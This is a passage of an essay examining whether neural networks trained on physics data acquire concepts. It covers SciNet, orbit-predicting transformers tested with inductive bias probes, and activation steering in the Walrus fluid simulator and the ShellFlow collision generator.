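The network then uses one stored number for several purposes, which is part of what Boge requires of a concept. He could object that the researchers chose all the tasks beforehand, whereas a person can connect damping to a subject she learns later. To answer him, someone could freeze the trained pendulum encoder and train a new decoder on questions about energy. If the new decoder needed far fewer examples than one attached to an untrained encoder, the damping unit would at least be reusable.

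### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

Iten and colleagues hope to go beyond pendulums and use networks like SciNet to find new formulations of quantum mechanics that make the same predictions as the present one. Boge doubts that anyone could simply read such a formulation off the middle layer. He points out that interpreting this layer was easy for the pendulum only because the researchers already knew which variables to plot the activations against.

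If SciNet had relied on a quantity that nobody has a concept for, the researchers would have had nothing to plot. This is the Actually Smart Hans Problem. Boge thinks it is likely to arise, though nothing about deep networks makes it inevitable.

Even without a known variable, researchers can change the input and watch the middle layer, or change the middle layer and watch the output. They can also count the units a network needs, as Iten and colleagues did for qubits, the simplest quantum systems. SciNet received the results of some measurements and had to predict the probabilities for another. The error stopped falling substantially at two middle units for one qubit and at six for a pair, which are the numbers of parameters in the standard theory. But researchers can't tell from the count what the parameters are, and Iten and colleagues admit that the details of what the units stored were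 hard to interpret.

Boge illustrates the gap between prediction and understanding with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. In 2020 a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that AlphaFold had improved the predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to shape. The example doesn't show that people lack this understanding because they lack a concept. A network might also succeed through thousands of small regularities that no single concept would sum up, and then physicists or biologists could not close the gap by inventing a concept.

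Boge expects that a network with real concepts could explain its findings to us, but having concepts is not enough for that. SciNet can only output positions, so it could not explain damping even if it had the concept.

Later extensions of SciNet have mostly tested it on problems with known answers. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) replaced the fixed weekly step with another network that computes how fast each middle unit changes. This removed the restriction that had favoured the heliocentric angles, but the units still tracked mixtures of those angles, and their rates of change were constant. For a body moving under gravity, the units tracked mixtures of its distance and radial velocity.

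Their most ambitious example concerns electron spin. In 1922, the Stern–Gerlach experiment sent silver atoms through a non-uniform magnetic field, which split the beam in two and helped lead physicists to the idea of spin. Li and colleagues simulated a uniform field, which leaves a single stripe. They found that the network needed four middle units. These closely matched mixtures of the two wave functions in Pauli's theory of spin and the slopes of those functions, with an average error of about 2 per cent. They conclude that a machine can find the hidden pattern from the single stripe.

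But they recognised the pattern by fitting the units to functions they took from Pauli's equation. A physicist in 1922 could have learned from the network that the data required four numbers, but would not have had those functions. The examples with charged particles and pairs of qubits in the follow-up by Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues also have known answers. In 2020, Krenn hoped that SciNet would be applied to the rotation of galaxies, where stars move faster than the visible matter can explain. Li and colleagues instead name the Dirac equation, which physicists have had since 1928, as a target for their future work.

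## A network that predicts planetary orbits

Boge predicts that a network with only a proxy for a quantity will fail when a task requires it to use that quantity together with related ones. Nobody tested the collider networks or SciNet on such a task, but *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on a network that predicts orbits.

They took the idea from the history of astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. He could predict where a planet would be but not explain why its path had this shape. Isaac Newton later explained it with his laws of motion and a law of gravitation,

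$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how hard the Sun pulls on a planet. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

### Near-perfect predictions

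Their network was a transformer with 109 million weights. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. The network received these positions one after another and learned to predict the next one. Its input did not include masses, velocities or forces.

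Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens as well. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The network then chose the next bin from a list, much as a language model chooses the next word. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

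On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because a distant planet hardly moves in a week. But even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine how a pattern continues. Someone who sees the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) will probably expect (4, 8), but infinitely many curves pass through those three points and miss (4, 8). Every learning method favours some continuations over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour continuations that depend on the quantities in that theory. They test for this preference with an inductive bias probe, which examines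 how a network learns something new. The linear probes on the jet classifier instead looked for information in a network's activations.

The probe is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples, in which a marker starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays. A network first learns to predict legal moves. The probe then has four steps:

1. The researchers propose a state, meaning the information that matters according to the theory they are testing. Here it is the square the marker is on.
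2. They invent a task by giving each square the label 0 or 1 at random. The sequences "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end on the third square, so they get the same label.
3. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, which means that they continue its training on the new task.
4. They record its answers for other sequences, then repeat the procedure with 100 different tasks, each time starting from the original network.

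Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m(x)$ the fine-tuned network's answer. The probe measures two things:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer whenever the state is the same. D-IB is high if it tends to give different answers when the states differ. Both scores are needed, because a network that answered 1 every time would score perfectly on R-IB and fail completely on D-IB. Two different squares often get the same label by chance, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

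For the orbits, the proposed state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which in Newton's mechanics determine what happens next. Each invented task was to predict a weighted sum of these quantities. Because the answers are continuous, Vafa and colleagues measured the distance between the network's answers for two inputs and compared it with the distance between the answers of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The two distances would match if the network extrapolated from the state, but they were far from matching. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

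The oracle had an unfair advantage, however, because it was given the planet's mass, which the network could not have worked out from the planet's positions. A planet much lighter than its star follows the same path whatever its mass. A second version of the experiment mostly removes this problem. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar ranges of masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals their masses. They also gave the transformer two correct answers from each system before asking for the rest, but the plot was still far from the diagonal.

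### A nonsensical law of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force, a quantity from Newton's mechanics. They fine-tuned it to predict the direction and size of the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct answer for 1 per cent of the positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces from the two most similar labelled states did well, so the labels were enough for a model that had the right state.

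They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. To find what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions, together with the true masses and distances.

| Source of the predictions | Formula, up to a constant factor |
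|---|---|
| Newton's law | $\dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$ |
| Network, sample 1 | $\left(\sin\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Network, sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Network, sample 3 | $\cos\!\left(\sin\!\left(\dfrac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| Network, sample 4 | $\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\dfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| Network, sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

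Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. It found $m_1/e^{r}$ for the transformer trained on pairs of bodies, a formula in which the force at least weakens with distance. But under Newton's law, doubling the distance always reduces the force to a quarter, whereas under this formula the reduction depends on the starting distance.

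The network's predictions probably don't follow any simple law in the masses and the distance. This is a safer conclusion than the one Vafa and colleagues draw, that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, and each was a random selection of 1,000 points from the same test set. When such similar samples produce such different formulas, probably none of the formulas describes the network well.

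This result fits Boge's prediction. The network succeeded at forecasting but failed when the task required it to relate positions to forces and masses. But Kepler would have failed too, because he had no law of gravitation, although he had the concepts of a planet, an orbit and a distance. The failure is therefore evidence that the network lacked Newton's concept of force, but the network may still have had other concepts.

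### What training on a board game leaves behind

The probe gave mixed results on other tasks. Besides the row of squares, Vafa and colleagues used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. The network receives only the list of moves, and the proposed state is the position of all the pieces. After training, every type of network in the study produced legal moves at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the probe's scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes sequences one item at a time. The untrained networks started the probe's tasks from random weights.

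| Network | Five squares, R-IB | Five squares, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On the row of squares, training on moves clearly helped the LSTM. In Othello, it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart and no better at treating identical boards alike. By this measure, a transformer that almost never makes an illegal move has no stronger tendency to use the board than one never trained on games.

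Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer ordinary questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces, and the same training looks better on this test. The transformer trained on moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. So its earlier training helped with a different task, which Boge's argument gives us reason not to expect. The probe's tasks attach arbitrary labels to whole boards, and a network could do badly on them while still having useful information about parts of the board.

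Vafa and colleagues also have evidence about what the networks use instead of the full board. Different boards can allow the same next moves. The fine-tuned networks were more likely to give two boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves, and a network trained to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong without changing the legal moves. Training to predict the next move didn't require the network to distinguish such boards. A collider classifier that computes only how close an event is to the mass peak would be a similar case.

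They also ran a small test, covering only five solar systems, on three general language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the missing strengths. The instructions mentioned a planet orbiting the Sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although anyone who guessed that the numbers followed an inverse-square law could have calculated all the missing ones from a single given value. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training texts, so the difficulty was presumably recognising that it applied.

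### From Kepler to Newton

Vafa and colleagues showed that their network failed at forces but did not explain why. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame choices in its design and training, beginning with the division of space into bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 adjustable numbers, which start out random. The lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and training has to establish which bins are close together.

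Liu and colleagues checked how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned the bins' positions. They fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its list of numbers, and the probe accounted for only about 86 per cent of the variation. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it became a fuzzy cloud. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a network cannot compute it without working out distances accurately.

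One might expect more data to solve this problem. In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the data cuts the unexplained share by a factor of about 2.2, and halving the number of bins cuts it by about 2.5. Taken at face value, the formula predicts an almost perfect map for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens. But with 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed markedly as they added data, which may be why such a large training set was not enough.

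This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have contained precise information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a non-linear way that their probe would miss. So the bins may have made forces hard, but not impossible, to learn.

They made three changes and tested them on a simpler set of simulated orbits with one planet and a fixed sun. First, they replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so that the network no longer had to learn which positions are close together. With these coordinates, however, small errors accumulated when the network used its own predictions as input for the next step, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away.

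Second, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training but still required the network to predict the correct next position. The network then learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs, including its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every size of training set they tried.

These two changes produced accurate orbits but not a precise representation of force. With 100 positions available as input, the network's activations instead contained the quantities that describe an ellipse: half its length, half its width, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and grows with the ellipse's elongation. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model. The third change was to let the network use only the two most recent positions, and this produced what they call a Newtonian model.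 They detected both with linear probes, for which they report the best result from any layer:

| Positions available | Variation explained, ellipse | Variation explained, force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | about 99.9% |

The effect of the third change is easy to understand from the mathematics. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

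$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf r(t) - \mathbf r(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 in units that make its speed 1 as well, with a time step of 0.2. It moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration has size 1 and points towards the sun, so the last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, and the result is (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network with two positions can make good predictions by computing this correction, and gravity supplies the acceleration. With a hundred positions, it can fit the whole ellipse instead.

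### Force without mass

The result weakens any argument that one orbit network's failure shows a limit on deep networks in general. A transformer trained differently learned to represent force, so the gap that Vafa and colleagues found seems to depend on the network's training and design.

Liu and colleagues did not fully supply the missing links, though. In their simulations, the sun always had the same mass, and they left the planet's mass out of the calculation. The force then depended only on the planet's position relative to the sun, which the network received directly. The network could not have learned from this data that a heavier sun pulls harder. The probe also could not distinguish force from acceleration, because the two were numerically the same, much as frequency and stiffness were hard to tell apart in SciNet's pendulum. The network therefore had no opportunity to learn the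 connection between mass and acceleration that is part of a physicist's concept of force.

Liu and colleagues also measured something different from Vafa and colleagues. They describe the earlier result as a failure of force to emerge in the network's internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues had tested what the network could learn from a few labels. Liu and colleagues did not repeat that test on their improved networks. A linear probe shows that the force can be read from the activations. There is some further reason to think that the network with two positions uses the force, since it needs a correction of this kind to predict well. But nobody removed the force from the activations to check this, or tested whether the network could use it for something else.

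Liu and colleagues also used their knowledge of physics to choose two positions, since Newton's equation contains the acceleration but no higher rate of change. They regard the restriction as a general assumption that the future depends on the recent past. That is fair, but someone studying an unknown system would not know how many past positions to include. They could not work it out from forecasting accuracy either, because the network with 100 positions made smaller errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. They speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They also admit that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for, so the Actually Smart Hans Problem remains.

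An earlier success relied on even more help. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

### Does fine-tuning find links or make them?

The most direct follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), keeps the bins and repeats a version of the force test. Christou, Kar and colleagues trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits, compared with ten million systems in the original study. They then gave each network a new output for force and fine-tuned all its weights on 25 correct forces per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, which is 1 if the prediction points exactly at the star and 0 if it is at right angles to that direction.

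The plain network averaged 0.337 over 16 test cases, and the best version averaged 0.544. The best version predicted positions relative to the star, and its training loss included an extra term that made its activations for each planet change more predictably as the planet moved. It still scored higher than the plain network (0.413 against 0.271) when Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning. These force results come from a single training run of each network, and even the best score is modest, since an arrow 57 degrees off target has a cosine of about 0.54.

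Improving a network's forecasts didn't necessarily improve its predictions of force. Training a network to predict angular momentum as well as positions reduced its average squared forecasting error from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, but its score for the direction of the force was only 0.363. This agrees with the main finding of Vafa and colleagues that a network can predict orbits well and still predict forces poorly.

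The low scores are surprising because the direction is easy to work out. The force on a planet points towards its star, and the input includes both positions. Christou and colleagues point out that mass has no effect on this direction, so a network that gets it wrong is missing something more basic than a link between force and mass. It may have trouble doing geometry with the coordinates, as Liu and colleagues suspected, or 25 examples may be too few to adapt what it has learned to this task. Either failure would support Boge's argument less than a failure specifically about mass.

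Success would not settle the matter either, because fine-tuning changes the weights. With enough labelled forces, a network with random weights could also learn to predict them, and nobody would say it had the link beforehand. Here too, it would help to know how many labels each network needs, but Vafa and colleagues report comparisons with untrained networks only for the row of squares and Othello, not for the orbits. Even if the trained network did learn faster, that might be because it had learned to handle positions rather than because it had a representation of force.

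A failure is also ambiguous, because the activations may contain the force even if fine-tuning on a few labels settles on other features that happen to fit them. One result from Christou and colleagues may be an example. They trained one network to predict forces as well as positions from the start, then replaced its force output and fine-tuned it like the others. It scored 0.280, lower than the network that had never been trained on forces. If the earlier training made the force readable from the activations, fine-tuning failed to use it. But the scores varied so much from orbit to orbit that the difference between the two networks may be due to chance.

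Boge's plasticity is about gaining new links, so it matters less to him whether a link existed before fine-tuning. A network that connected force with mass after a handful of examples, and could then use the connection in other tasks, would meet much of his requirement even if fine-tuning had created the link. None of the orbit networks has done this. To test for it, researchers could take the network with two positions, train it on stars of different masses, and fine-tune it on a few questions about energy. They could then remove the representation of force from its activations. If its forecasts and its answers about energy both got worse, it would be using one representation for both.

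## A fluid simulator and a collision generator whose outputs can be steered

None of the orbit studies tested how changing a trained network's activations affects its predictions. Researchers have tested this in two other physics networks: Walrus, which simulates fluids and similar systems, and ShellFlow, which generates particle collisions. They used activation steering, which means finding a direction in activation space that separates two conditions, adding it to the activations while the network runs, and measuring how the output changes.

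The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (5, 5) when the input contains a vortex and (2, 1) when it does not. The difference, (3, 4), is the direction for vortices. If a new input without a vortex gives the activations (2, 0), adding half of the direction turns them into (3.5, 2), and the later layers continue from there. In general,

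$$a' = a + \alpha\,\Delta,$$

where $a$ stands for the activations, $\Delta$ for the direction and $\alpha$ for the strength of the steering. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* explains that this step changes both how closely the activations line up with the direction and their overall length, which in the example grows from 2 to about 4. Some researchers therefore shrink the result back to its original length, so that only the change in alignment remains.

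If steering works, the direction can affect the output. To find out whether the network ordinarily uses it, researchers still have to ablate it.

### Vortices in a fluid simulator

Walrus is a large transformer that receives a series of snapshots of a physical system and predicts the next one. Each snapshot is a grid of numbers for quantities such as pressure and velocity. Its developers trained Walrus on The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of 16 kinds of numerical simulation, from heated fluids and sound waves to exploding stars.

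Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, asked whether Walrus represents physical phenomena in a way that carries over between systems. They note that there is less reason to expect human concepts in a network like Walrus than in a language model. Text already reflects how people categorize the world, but a network trained on grids of numbers would have to infer any such structure from how the numbers change.

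Fear and colleagues began with shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The layers may stay smooth and parallel (laminar flow) or roll up into vortices. They recorded the activations in the last block before Walrus converts them into a prediction, and averaged them separately over 18 simulations with vortices and 10 without. The difference between the two averages was their vortex direction. When they added this direction to the activations, they first scaled it to the activations' size, then rescaled the result to the activations' original length.

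Subtracting the direction progressively weakened the two prominent vortices in a flow as the strength rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and 1.0, until the flow was smooth and parallel. This result alone is not very convincing, because Walrus predicts how each part of the grid will change, and the subtraction might just have set those changes to zero. In that case the flow, which started out laminar, would have stayed laminar.

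Adding the direction to a laminar flow is a better test, because the flow would not form a vortex without it. At strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4, small disturbances and the beginnings of rotation appeared, and at 0.4 to 0.5, well-formed vortices appeared. However, these flows had the same viscosity and diffusion settings as some of the simulations used to compute the averages, so the test does not show how far the direction generalises.

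Fear and colleagues found two more directions in the same way. One came from simulations that differed only in how fast a dye spreads through the fluid. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The other came from simulations that were physically identical but had different frame rates, and adding it made a vortex form earlier.

### The same directions in gases and chemicals

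The transfer tests come closer than anything in the older physics studies to what Boge asks for, since they use one representation in several settings. Fear and colleagues took the directions from shear flow and added them to Walrus while it simulated three other systems:

- Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid heated from below and cooled from above forms rising and sinking currents;
- a mixture of two gases without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations and develops shock fronts, where the density jumps;
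- a Gray–Scott reaction, in which two chemicals react and spread, and form spots, mazes, spirals or small moving blobs known as gliders.

The original direction had separate values for every place on the grid. For these tests, Fear and colleagues mostly used a version averaged over all places and times, which keeps what kind of activation to change but not where. They applied it at a strength of 0.1, either positive or negative.

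| System | Direction | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated fluid | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger | Less convection |
| Gases | Vortex | More and larger rotating regions, especially at shock fronts | Fewer and smaller rotating regions |
| Gases | Speed | Shock fronts move faster | Shock fronts move more slowly |
| Chemicals | Vortex | Gliders turn into spirals | – |

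The gas results make physical sense, because one would expect vortices to form at shock fronts. The results for the heated fluid were less straightforward. Its pressure changed far more than its convection. When the direction kept its separate values for each place, convection increased whether the researchers added the direction or subtracted it.

Fear and colleagues were most surprised by the chemical reaction, because nothing in it flows. If $A$ and $B$ are the concentrations of the two chemicals, the equations are

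$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t} = D_A\nabla^2 A - AB^2 + f(1-A), \qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial t} = D_B\nabla^2 B + AB^2 - (f+k)B.$$

The first term in each equation describes spreading, $AB^2$ the reaction, and the rest the supply and removal of chemicals. The equations contain no velocity, so the system cannot have a vortex in the fluid sense. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned a representation of rotation or spiralling that is not tied to any one kind of system.

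This is a clear advance on SciNet, which was trained on one system at a time and could not use its damping unit on any other. The church generator did not draw a door in the sky even when researchers forced the door units on, whereas Walrus produced spirals in a setting where nobody would expect a vortex. Such recombination is part of what Camp requires of a concept.

But Walrus had learned from The Well, which contains all four systems, and it uses the same final block for all of them. That block comes just before the output, so some of its activations may represent curved shapes in general. A spiral of dye and a spiral of chemicals look alike, and a network that has to predict both might well use the same activations for both. Boge could call this a link between two sets of pictures. A person's concept of a spiral also applies to things that share only their shape, such as snail shells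 and galaxies, so Walrus might have something like that concept without the concept of a vortex.

### A real vortex or the look of one

Fear and colleagues call their first direction "vorticity", a word with an exact meaning in physics. If $u$ is the horizontal velocity of a two-dimensional flow and $v$ the vertical velocity, the vorticity is

$$\omega = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u}{\partial y}.$$

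Vorticity measures how fast a tiny piece of the fluid spins. Suppose a laminar flow moves one metre per second faster for every metre of height. Its vorticity is −1 per second everywhere, although nothing in it swirls. Both groups of simulations therefore had vorticity, but they differed in whether it had gathered into vortices. The direction matches the everyday idea of a swirl better than it matches vorticity.

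Fear and colleagues also leave open whether the swirls are physically correct. They consider three possibilities: Walrus may create a realistic small disturbance and then simulate how it develops, it may simulate a changed but consistent physics, or it may only be "cosmetically shifting the output" to resemble a vortex. They add that it is hard to say what a correct result would be when one forces a phenomenon into a system where it does not belong.

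Some of the observations are evidence of real physics. Steering changed the pressure and velocity along with the dye, and the changes persisted as the simulation continued. A flow already close to forming vortices needed only weak steering, as one would expect if steering supplied a small disturbance. Flows further from forming vortices needed stronger steering, and their pressure and vertical velocity were badly distorted by the time a vortex appeared, if one appeared at all.

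The coordinated changes are weaker evidence than they seem. A difference between averages contains everything that distinguishes the two groups, including the typical pressure and velocity around a vortex. Adding it could therefore change these quantities together even if Walrus had no link between them.

Another problem is that the direction with separate values for each place also contains an average picture of where the vortices were. Subtracting it from one flow inverted the pressure pattern, when removing the vortices should have made the pattern flatter. Subtracting the averaged direction gave a better result. But even at a strength of 0.7, the averaged direction produced a smaller and less well-formed vortex, so the most impressive vortices may come partly from the picture contained in the first direction.

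Researchers could settle part of this by calculation. In a two-dimensional fluid of constant density with no outside forces, viscosity can reduce the maximum vorticity, but nothing can increase it. A real vortex forms when vorticity already in the layers gathers in one place. If a steered vortex has stronger vorticity than any part of the original flow, it is not a solution of the fluid's equations. Researchers could also stop steering after a few steps, run the disturbed flow forward in both Walrus and an ordinary simulation program, and compare the results.

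Fear and colleagues judged their results by eye and report no such measurements and no comparison with random directions. They conclude that steerable features increase confidence that such networks learn physical principles rather than superficial correlations. The transfer to other systems makes a purely local correlation unlikely, but it does not rule out a general correlation between shapes, which would explain the spirals in the chemical reaction at least as well as a physical principle would.

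### A network that generates collisions

ShellFlow's output is easier to measure, because each generated collision is a list of energies and directions from which anyone can calculate a mass. ShellFlow is also the closest successor to the collider classifiers, though it generates collisions instead of sorting them. In *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching*, Kato, Urquía-Calderón and colleagues (2026) trained it on real collisions recorded by ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN. They kept 5 per cent of their roughly 825 million collisions for testing. The network is small, with about 3 million weights.

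For each event, ShellFlow receives the types and charges of the particles, the missing sideways momentum and some information about the quality of the measurements. It then generates the particles' energies and directions. It starts from random values and changes them in 200 small steps. To train it, the program mixes a real event $x_1$ with random values $x_0$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and the network has to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the change that leads from the random values to the event. (For the particles' directions, the program follows curves on a sphere instead of straight lines.) Many different events could lie behind the same mixture, so the network learns the average change. Following these average changes step by step turns new random values into new events.

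Nobody told ShellFlow which muons came from a Z boson. Yet when Kato and colleagues calculated the masses of the generated muon pairs, they found peaks at the masses of the Z and of two lighter particles. These are the J/ψ, at 3.10 GeV, which consists of a charm quark and its antiquark, and the Υ, at 9.46 GeV, which consists of a bottom quark and its antiquark. (The Υ has two slightly heavier relatives, and ShellFlow merged all three into one peak.)

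Training on real data removes one of Boge's worries, that a network might pick up artefacts of a simulation, but recorded collisions have peculiarities too. ATLAS registers fewer muons at right angles to the beam because its builders left a gap there for cables and other equipment, and ShellFlow reproduces this shortfall. Like the living-room generator that learned to draw white stripes, it learned features of the recordings as well as of the things recorded. It also generates slightly too few particles of every type near the same angle, including types for which the detector has no gap. Kato and colleagues suspect that this comes from the coordinates they chose for the directions. The flaw is small and has no physical meaning, but nobody has shown that the network connects it with mass.

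### How much the network was told about mass

Kato and colleagues built two pieces of physics into ShellFlow. One is the relation between a single particle's energy, momentum and mass, which every generated particle obeys automatically. The other is the formula for invariant mass, which they used in an auxiliary loss.

For this loss, they gave the network a second output that plays no part in generating events but shares the earlier layers with the first. The training program uses it to calculate the invariant mass of every pair, triple and group of four particles, and compares the results with the masses in the real event. It also gives more weight to masses that the network produces too rarely. If $r$ is the number of generated groups near some mass divided by the number there should be, the weight is

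$$w = \frac{1}{\tfrac23 r^5 + \tfrac13}.$$

When the network produces as many groups as it should, $r$ and the weight are both 1. The weight rises to about 2.8 if the network produces half as many, and falls to about 0.05 if it produces twice as many. Training therefore pushes the network to fill in any missing peak.

ShellFlow never received the mass of the Z as a number, but its loss included the calculation of masses and penalised errors in them, so it would be misleading to say that it discovered mass on its own. Kato and colleagues accept this, and describe the position of the peaks as fidelity to the data rather than something that emerged without supervision. The Higgs classifier that received only momenta had no such help from its loss.

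To see how much the help mattered, they trained four versions of the network, each for two passes through the data instead of the usual 30. The table shows how far the generated masses of muon pairs were from the real ones. The measure compares two histograms bin by bin and is 0 when they are identical.

| Masses around | Both pieces of physics | Auxiliary loss only | Single-particle relation only | Neither |
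|---|---|---|---|---|
| J/ψ | 0.129 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Υ | 0.047 | 0.384 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| Z | 0.008 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.162 |

Only the full version produced peaks for the J/ψ and the Υ. All four versions produced a peak for the Z, although it was worse in the three reduced ones. A network can therefore learn something about the Z from energies and directions alone, without any loss that involves mass. The reduced versions might also have produced peaks for the J/ψ and the Υ if trained longer, but Kato and colleagues did not try this.

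ShellFlow also learned some relationships that can't be described in terms of masses. When a Z decays, the negative muon goes forward more or less often than the positive one, depending on the mass of the pair and on how the Z interacts with left-handed and right-handed particles. Swapping the two muons leaves their invariant mass the same, so ShellFlow could not have learned this asymmetry from the auxiliary loss. Physicists can use the size of the asymmetry to calculate a constant related to the weak mixing angle. Kato and colleagues obtained 0.2366 from the generated muons and 0.2369 from the real ones, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0008.

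Even so, they do not claim that ShellFlow has learned physics. They write, under the heading "Physics or statistics?", that comparing distributions cannot settle whether it has, and that the answer has to come from the network's internal representations.

### Finding a direction for the Z boson

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues, who include the team behind ShellFlow, looked for that answer by steering. They first used differences between average activations, the method that had worked for Walrus. Steering along the resulting directions changed the generated masses, but the researchers could not interpret the changes physically.

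For each muon pair, they then calculated the gradient, which is how much the final mass would rise or fall if any one of the two muons' activations changed slightly. ShellFlow has 128 activations per particle in each block, so each gradient is a list of 256 numbers, and there is one list for each of the 200 steps. Adding a direction to the activations changes the mass most when the direction lines up with the gradient.

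They wanted a direction that would move the Z and nothing else. Suppose there are only two activations, and the gradient is (0.8, 0.6) for pairs near the Z and (1, 0) for all other pairs. Adding (0.8, 0.6) would have the largest effect on the Z, but it would also move the other pairs by 80 per cent as much. Adding (0, 1) has only 60 per cent of the effect on the Z and leaves the other pairs alone. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues looked for the equivalent of (0, 1) at each step. They chose the direction $\xi$ that maximises

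$$\lambda = \frac{R_Z(\xi)}{R_Z(\xi) + R_{\text{other}}(\xi)},$$

where $R_Z$ is the average squared alignment between $\xi$ and the gradients of pairs near the Z. $R_{\text{other}}$ is the corresponding sum for pairs near the J/ψ, pairs near the Υ and all remaining pairs.

In the second of the network's six blocks, $\lambda$ averaged 0.91. For randomly chosen groups of pairs, the best direction reached only about 0.3. The network evidently treats pairs near the Z differently from other pairs. But the researchers themselves defined the Z pairs, as those with masses within 10 GeV of the Z, and the search used these labels. One could search for a direction for any range of masses in the same way.

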